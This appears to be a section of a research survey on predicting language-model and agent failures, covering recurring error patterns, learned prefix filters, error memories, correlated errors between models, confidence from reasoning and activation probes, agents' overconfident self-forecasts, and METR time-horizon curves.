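Recalibration uses only the confidence score of each past answer and whether it was correct. A record of failures can also contain the mistakes themselves, such as a date in the wrong format or a call to a function that doesn't exist. A predictor could give low confidence to answers that show signs of these mistakes, but only if the mistakes recur in a form that a program can recognize before the answer is graded.

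### How often do errors recur?

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured how often an agent's failures resembled later ones. The agent attempted 500 tasks from Formula, a financial reasoning benchmark, writing lessons for itself as it went, and failed 142 of them (28.4%). The researchers embedded each failure's error description and suspected cause, and called two failures related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) were related to at least one later failure, 73 to at least five, and 17 to at least twenty.

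The 81% depends heavily on the similarity threshold. All the descriptions are about the same kind of task, so unrelated failures may have similar embeddings. An early failure also has more than a hundred later ones to match, so a low rate of chance matches can produce a high figure. If 4% of all pairs passed the threshold independently by chance, about 82% of failures would have at least one later match. But only about 23% would have five or more, compared with the 51% that Nguyen and colleagues found. The descriptions therefore do cluster, although some clusters may come from vague diagnoses that fit many different errors.

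The count also leaves out the 358 tasks that the agent solved, and predicting failure requires knowing how those differ from the tasks it failed. If 81% of failures and 75% of successes resemble an earlier failure, a task with that resemblance will fail 30% of the time, barely above the average of 28.4%. If only 20% of successes have the resemblance, such a task will fail 62% of the time. Always predicting the average gives a Brier score of 0.203. Using the resemblance leaves that score almost unchanged in the first case and lowers it to 0.138 in the second. The resemblance would also have to be visible in the task or the answer, because the diagnosis is written only after grading.

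A different way to look for recurrence is to sort failures into categories by hand. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, tested nine agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and inspected 400 failed runs. They found six recurring patterns:

| Pattern | What the agent does | All failures | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor capture | Edits a file whose name resembles the right one | 24.6% | 27.1% | 22.8% |
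| Redundant inspection | Keeps reading the same file without acting | 19.1% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Shell over-reach | Uses a broad system command that changes other files | 17.8% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Locale mismatch | Writes dates or numbers in another country's format | 15.2% | 6.8% | 21.4% |
| Premature termination | Stops after completing part of the task | 13.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Schema violation | Produces a badly formed action | 9.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

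Locale mismatch is the most promising pattern for predicting failures, because the language of a task is known before the agent starts. It was most common in Chinese, where it accounted for 26.9% of failures. The probability that a task fails because of locale mismatch is lower, since these percentages count only failed tasks. If an agent fails half of its non-English tasks and locale mismatch accounts for 21.4% of those failures, it causes about 11% of all its non-English tasks to fail.

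The mix of errors also depends on the agent. Ranaldi and colleagues classified every failed run by its outcome. Among failed runs, the stronger models most often produced wrong output, while the weakest most often ran out of steps, which accounted for 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B. A predictor that learned from one agent's failures could therefore rely on the wrong signs when applied to another.

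### Learning error patterns automatically

Sorting failures by hand is slow, and the resulting categories are too broad for a program to check. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) automates the process with an algorithm called PALLA, which produces prefix filters. These are small Python functions that check whether the beginning of an output already contains an error or is likely to lead to one.

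1. PALLA samples outputs from the target model.
2. A checker, such as a compiler, separates the valid outputs from the invalid ones.
3. PALLA groups the invalid outputs by the type of error that the checker reports.
4. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the invalid outputs in a group along with valid ones, and writes filters for that group.
5. PALLA tests each filter. It must catch invalid outputs from its group without blocking valid ones. If it fails, GPT-5.4-mini gets the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times, after which PALLA discards the filter.

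The researchers ran this process three times for each model because blocking one kind of error changes which others appear. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote TypeScript, one type of syntax error occurred in 260 of 500 programs before filtering and in 7 after the first round, while another type of error rose from 23 to 51.

A filter may block outputs that are valid in principle, as long as the target model almost never produces them. The condition is

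$$P(\text{output is valid and the filter triggers})<\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number and the probability is over the model's own outputs. For example, one filter rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with blank space. This is a bad rule in general, but when Qwen2.5-1.5B begins that way, it nearly always goes on to write nothing.

PALLA uses a small sample to estimate whether a filter blocks valid programs. About 16% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs compile, so 500 outputs contain about 80 valid ones. A filter that blocks none of these could still block nearly 4% of the model's valid programs (95% upper bound). The risk may be higher because GPT-5.4-mini was given valid outputs while writing the filters and because there are many filters.

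Kim and colleagues tested PALLA on five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The four tasks were writing functions in MLIR (a language used inside compilers), designing drug-like molecules, summarizing workplace dialogues without leaking private data, and writing TypeScript. The last two columns give averages over the models.

| Task | Outputs sampled per round | Errors caught, lowest to highest model | Errors caught by own filters | Errors caught by another model's filters |
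|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 50 | 49% to 85% | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Molecules | 100 | 45% to 74% | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summaries | 500 | 56% to 95% | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript | 500 | 4% to 99% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

A few filters often accounted for most of the errors caught. The 20 filters for Qwen2.5-7B on MLIR together caught 74.2% of its errors, and the three most active caught 51.7%. One of them checks only for three operators that the model had invented, yet it triggered on 35% of the errors.

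The lowest figure, 4%, is for Gemma 3 12B writing TypeScript. Gemma's programs compiled 95% of the time, so the sample contained only 25 failures to learn from. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than Gemma, so PALLA would probably need very large samples, or harder tasks, to learn much about their errors.

Filters made for one model also work on another when both models make the same errors. In the summaries, every model's most common error was revealing a name, in phrases such as "approved by John", so filters from another model caught 0.82 times as many errors as the model's own. The ratio was only 0.35 for MLIR and 0.24 for molecules. The TypeScript ratio of 0.95 is misleading because Gemma often puts a blank line before a correct program, so Qwen's blank-space filter triggers on most of Gemma's outputs, correct or not.

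### Does catching errors improve the output?

PALLA can apply the filters while the model is writing. When one triggers, the sampler abandons the attempt, blocks that beginning and starts again. With 132 filters, this raised the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs that compiled from 16% to 70% on 50 new TypeScript problems. The model solved 29 of the problems at least once in ten attempts, up from 16. The other models solved the same number as before or slightly more, so a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

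The restarts increased the number of tokens by 27% to 61% on the first three tasks, but about tenfold for Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript. If all the problems were equally hard, retrying until the compiler accepted a program would take about six attempts, which would use fewer tokens than the restarts did. The real number of attempts would be higher because problems differ in difficulty. Still, the filters make most sense where the checker is too slow or unavailable when the model is in use.

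A filter can't catch some errors without also blocking valid code. If `list.print` doesn't exist but `list.printAll` does, a filter that blocks `list.print` also blocks the beginning of `list.printAll`.

### Turning failures into written rules

Another approach is to write down lessons from past failures and put them in the model's prompt. Developers use these error memories to prevent mistakes and usually evaluate them by the model's accuracy.

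Adding more lessons can make the model much worse. Nguyen and colleagues studied an agent that could add lessons to its memory but never change or delete them. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, validation accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the memory held 919 entries, or about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%. In at least 90.6% of the final samples, the agent either gave no recognizable answer or didn't return the required four labels. The prompt had become so long and cluttered that the agent no longer followed the basic instructions, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about whether the lessons were true.

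Their own method, REPAIR, can also revise, merge and delete lessons. It keeps a separate memory of failures, and records a failure only if the task's checker finds a mismatch with the reference answer. It doesn't count faults in the surrounding software or rely on a language model's opinion that something went wrong. When the agent finishes a new task, REPAIR retrieves similar past failures to help diagnose what happened. REPAIR reached an accuracy of 80.5% on Formula and 59.7% on FiNER, compared with 70.0% and 53.6% for the method that only adds lessons. The two methods differ in both lesson editing and failure memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failure memory contributed.

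*Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) describes MemAPO, a system that turns successful answers into strategy templates and failed ones into general warnings. For each question, MemAPO retrieves the templates that fit but includes all the warnings. Liang, Bei and colleagues tested the two kinds of memory separately, and the table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

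| Memory in the prompt | AQuA-RAT | Gaokao MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 39.4% |
| Warnings from failures | 77.9% | 60.2% |
| Templates from successes | 80.5% | 61.0% |
| Both | 82.5% | 62.2% |

Warnings alone helped a great deal, but adding them to the templates gained only 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The test sets have 154 and 251 problems, so each gain is about three more right answers and could easily be chance. Most of what the model learned from its failures seems to have been available from its successes too. Some of the benefit may also come from prompting the model to work more carefully, since the version without memory answered directly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 69.5% on AQuA-RAT but lowered it to 35.5% on the other set.

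These accuracy gains don't show that the memory can predict which answers will be wrong. A warning to check the units, for example, could improve every answer a little without predicting any failures.

### When a record of failure causes repetition

An agent usually also has a short-term record of its failures. When a tool call fails, the surrounding software adds the call and its error message to the agent's context so that the agent can correct the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this can make small models less likely to correct it. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools, and also tested three of them on repairing Python programs.

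For each failed call, Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call before and after the failure entered the context. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the model always picked its most likely next token, it wrote the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. Let $C$ be the earlier context, $a$ the failed call, $e$ the error message and $n$ the neutral message. The total change then splits into two parts:

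$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,e)}{P(a\mid C)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,n)}{P(a\mid C)}}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,e)}{P(a\mid C,a,n)}}_{\text{error message}}$$

Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The models tended to repeat the call because its text was in their context, and the error message did little to counteract this.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, varying how failures were recorded. The last column gives the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

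| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error stay in the context | 42% | 31% |
| The prompt also says not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The software deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| The software blocks the failed call's exact text | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed call restores the context that produced it, so a model that always picks the most likely token makes the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Blocking the text of the failed call nearly stopped the repetition, but the model solved no more tasks, because avoiding one wrong call doesn't supply the right one. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan doesn't explain why. With only 24 tasks, each task accounts for about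 four percentage points of the success rate.

The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and today's leading agents are far larger than any of these models. In a straight-line extrapolation, the effect would disappear somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which of the six models is left out. Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate.

A separate correctness predictor can store the exact text of failed calls without this risk, because it doesn't write the next call. It also doesn't need to learn a pattern to detect an exact repeat. If nothing relevant has changed since the first attempt, comparing the text is enough to predict another failure.

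### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A record of one model's errors helps predict another's only if the two fail in similar ways. They can fail on the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

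| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. Among models on Hugging Face, where designs are public, those with the same architecture also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures.

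Some of this agreement has causes other than shared misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so agreement easily exceeds a baseline that treats them as equally likely. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and six of those seven had a faulty key or more than one right option. Such cases were rare, but the near-unanimous answers make them look the most like shared mistakes.

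Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. It compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

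A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should give the same answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their chosen answers. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

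Shared errors make another model's agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are both right on 72% of questions, both wrong on 12%, and split on the rest. If they choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 95% of the time. If they do so in 87% of those cases, the rate *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports for failing models, an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time. In that benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

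Shared errors also affect predictors that use their own knowledge to judge answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A predictor built on a model similar to the one it judges may therefore approve the errors the two share, unless training on graded answers has corrected this.

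Similarity between models makes a record of errors more useful, because one model's known mistakes are more likely to be another's. How much it helps depends on the task. The multiple-choice results suggest a lot of overlap, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Models can fail in many more ways when they write code or design molecules, and PALLA's filters for those tasks mostly missed other models' errors. The multiple-choice results are therefore not a good reason to expect one model's record to work for another model's code.

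### Showing people how similar cases turned out

People can also use a record of past errors when deciding whether to trust a prediction. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 American adults, who guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest with 80% accuracy, not a language model. The researchers grouped similar cases by training a decision tree to predict where the random forest would be wrong. In one condition, participants saw the AI's accuracy for the group each new case belonged to.

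| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 0.780 |
| Prediction | 0.790 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 0.796 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 0.825 |

Showing participants the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved their scores compared with having no AI, but no more than showing the AI's ordinary confidence did. Scores were 0.025 higher than with the AI's prediction alone, with a standard error of about 0.017, so the difference may be due to chance. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 0.800, since the AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

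The choice of cases also meant that the study couldn't test whether accuracy on similar cases reveals errors that confidence misses. The researchers selected cases where the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were either both above 80% or both below. Both numbers were low for four of the AI's eight errors, which gave participants a useful warning, but high for the other four, which was misleading. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants in both groups were less likely to follow the AI on the errors with a warning, but more likely to follow it on the misleading ones.

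The same four researchers and a co-author from a medical centre later presented the study as guidance for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). According to its abstract, information about similar past cases improved decisions and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support the second claim well. People shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed its confident errors slightly less often than people shown its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract also omits that the group shown confidence had the highest average score. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so physicians might respond differently.

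### Would error patterns improve calibrated predictions?

Using filters to predict correctness requires knowing how often they trigger on failures and on good outputs, and how often the model fails. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time, and its filters trigger on 74% of the failures and 2% of the good outputs. An output that triggers a filter is then right about 6% of the time, and one that doesn't is right about 90% of the time. Using these two percentages as confidence gives a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.21 for always giving a confidence of 0.7.

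That would be a large improvement, but it depends on the same errors recurring. Unfamiliar errors make such a predictor overconfident. If the filters catch only 24% of the failures on a new task and nothing else changes, an output that triggers no filter is right 75% of the time, but the predictor still assigns it a 90% chance of being right.

A convincing test would fix the patterns and confidence values first, then apply them to answers the model gives later. The count in DeepEdu-F was made after the run had finished, which is easier than predicting the next failure. The test should also include whole tasks absent from the record. PALLA's TypeScript problems were new, but they used the same language and compiler, so the same syntax errors could be expected to recur.

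The simplest baseline always outputs the model's average accuracy in the record. Error patterns must beat it, but that isn't enough, because a pattern can work merely by identifying a hard subject or language. WORLDBENCH's locale mismatches, for example, are concentrated outside English, where agents also do worse overall. A stronger baseline would use the average accuracy for each subject and language, and an even stronger one would add the model's own confidence and output consistency. Adding error patterns to these signals should lower the Brier score. Patterns could be particularly useful for mistakes that a model repeats every time, since resampling can't expose those.

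Xiao and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave a predictor similar graded cases, but they didn't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of the facts in those cases.

The test also has to measure prediction separately from prevention. If a warning leads the model to correct its answer, the prediction of failure is wrong even though the warning was useful. PALLA's first round of filters almost eliminated one syntax error and made another more common, so confidence estimates fitted to the original outputs would no longer apply. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the predictions without showing them to the model. They could also show the model warnings on a random half of the tasks, then measure calibration on the other half and prevention by the difference in accuracy between the halves.

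## Can success on long reasoning and agent tasks be predicted?

Most of the predictors described so far estimate whether a single short reply is correct. An agent, a language model that works through a task with tools, may read files, edit code and run tests dozens of times before anyone can grade the result. Reasoning models write out a long solution within one reply before they answer. In both cases the result depends on a chain of steps, and a predictor can estimate the chance of success before, during or after it.

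### Why multiplying the steps misleads

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and all ten have to be right. If mistakes are independent, the probability of success is

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60$$

With fifty steps it is only 8%.

This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the model completes the ten-step task about 90% of the time.

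Whether errors at different steps are independent matters just as much. Even without corrections, 95% accuracy per step on a ten-step task is compatible with any success rate from 50% to 95%. The success rate is 95% if the model misunderstands 5% of tasks, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It falls to 50% if no attempt contains more than one mistake, because the mistakes are then spread over ten times 5%, or half, of the attempts.

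For agents, the accuracy of a step is often undefined anyway. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a long task has many valid routes, so several different actions may be right at the same moment. It therefore asks for confidence in the final result at every step $t$:

$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the task ends in success, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. Calibrated forecasts for individual tasks can change as information comes in, but their average over all tasks must equal the overall success rate at every stage. If the average changes between stages, the forecasts must be miscalibrated at some stage.

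The same work warns against pooling forecasts from different steps and tasks into one score. An agent that is still working after sixty steps may well fail, so forecasts based only on the step count could separate failures from successes in a pooled score.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models. Each model solved a question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons across six datasets. The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions, where reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

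| Chat model → reasoning model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The gains are real but start from a low level. On NonambigQA, only two of the six reasoning models had a better Brier score than a constant predictor that outputs the model's average accuracy. The evidence may also be slightly weaker than it looks, because QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical figures on every dataset, probably due to a copying error.

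To see where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily over the course of the reasoning in reasoning models, but not in chat models. Exploring alternatives and backtracking seemed to matter most, since removing them made calibration significantly worse. Asking models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little, much as Damani and colleagues found with their RLVR model. Chat models also improved when the prompt included examples of this slower style of reasoning.

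These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's. The 2026 CALIBER experiments support the same conclusion, since nearly all the useful information in the larger model's confidence appeared after it had reasoned.

### Do activations show when the reasoning is right?

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe can predict if these intermediate answers are correct. They split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each part. They then trained a small network to predict each grade from the model's activations at the end of that part. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

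They did this for six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME) and one of logic puzzles (KnowLogic). ECE on familiar questions was usually below 0.1, but it reached 0.14 on AIME. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
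| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

When the probe trained on logic was applied to mathematics, mostly its calibration suffered. It ranked AIME answers better than logic answers, but its confidence on AIME was off by 0.31 on average. The probe trained on mathematics got worse at ranking answers when it was applied to logic.

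Stopping the reasoning once the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. So the models had often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that could be predicted from their activations to be probably right.

The probe also worked before the model had written the answer. A tenth of the way through a part, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 79% at its best. Some of this early accuracy may come from detecting how hard the problem is. The test pools answers to easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show how well the probe separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

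### What do agents predict about their own success?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real project. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, forecast whether each attempt would succeed. Before the work began, it could read the project but not run code. Later it saw the work so far, and finally the finished change.

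All three models were overconfident about the finished work, with average forecasts of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. Before the work began, Gemini's average was 99%, so its forecasts could differ very little between tasks. The table shows AUROC at each stage.

| Time of the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
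| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before starting a task did slightly better than ordinary reviews of the result. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewing model more confident and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

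Average confidence drifts during the tasks, which couldn't happen if the forecasts were calibrated. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 17% at three quarters, and 61% for the finished change. Confidence fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop gave almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, this only lowered all the forecasts by a similar amount. Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts reduced ECE to 0.01, but forecasting 35% for every task would achieve the same ECE. For Claude and Gemini, the forecasts fell more on failed tasks, which suggests the search found some real faults.

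Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before work on the tasks began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes a larger test of ten OpenAI and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and forecast whether they would succeed after every tool call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved AUROC. Their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail too, and the improvement disappeared.

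Reasoning models did no better than the others in this test, which seems to conflict with the results of Yoon and colleagues. The results may differ because a model can check its answer to a trivia question by reasoning about it and finding a rival answer, but a programming agent can't check its work against the unseen tests that determine whether it succeeds.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, a large open model from 2026, and 38 points too high for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the forecasts were 15 and 41 points too high. Both models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

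Forecasts that are always high come closer to the actual success rate as agents solve more tasks, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does experience of failure help?

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine short programming contracts. A model could accept or decline each one after seeing the results of its earlier contracts. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

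Every model still forecast a success rate above 50% after eight contracts. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more selective, and their profits rose. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing.

The profits came mainly from selectivity. The models became more cautious after failures, but AUROC improved only slightly, so they learned little about which tasks they would fail. A model with modest discrimination gains nothing from it if it accepts every contract, but if it accepts only the half it considers most promising and solves 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning to prevent models from solving a task before forecasting, so current reasoning agents might learn more.

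### Predictors trained on whole runs

One can also train a predictor on graded runs instead of asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) collects confidence signals from every step and trains a simple model on how they change and fluctuate over the run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) finds that predictors using activations work better than methods based on the agent's visible output on interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. The three open models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading agents.

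### Task length as a predictor

The time a skilled person needs for a task is a predictor that requires nothing from the agent once somebody has graded its work on other tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks, averages the times of the successful attempts, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

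$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$. The number $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p=0.5$, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

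In METR's 2025 results, the 80% horizon was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The middle column below shows the success rates this curve predicts for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The last column shows what the rates would be if the agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, as in the calculation for independent steps.

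| Time a person needs | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 10 hours | 20% | 3% |

Success rates fall much more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if each step failed independently. Agents may be correcting their mistakes, or long tasks may vary so much in difficulty that some remain easy for an agent.

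Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Across tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, the time a person needs was a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. But between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changed. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted success on held-out groups of tasks somewhat better than METR's curve did.

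### Why is the curve a poor guide to a single task?

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that a curve fitted to its results predicts 50% success on tasks that take people that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The curve gives all of these tasks a success probability near 50%. These predictions are right on average, but their Brier score is 0.25. If GPT-5 solves each task in the last group half the time, a predictor that knew every task's own success rate would score about 0.08.

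Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and the curve predicting success from human completion time gave the right probability for each task, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Success therefore depends mostly on fixed properties of the agent and the task, which a better predictor could in principle detect. Human completion time is a single number and misses much of this information. Demand ratings describe a task in more detail, but Zhou and colleagues tested them on questions, not on long agent tasks.

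Discrimination depends heavily on the mix of task lengths. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve's AUROC would be 0.86 on an equal mix of 15-minute and 16-hour tasks, but 0.5 on tasks that all take two hours.

For a new task, somebody also has to estimate how long it would take a human. METR relied on expert estimates for 29% of its tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double was much more robust. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, a user who misjudges one task's length by a factor of 2.3 would predict a 33% or 67% chance of success instead of 50%.

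### How far does the curve reach in late 2026?

Few of METR's earlier tasks are long enough to test the leading agents. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.6, that interval implies a predicted success rate between 33% and 81% on a 12-hour task. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

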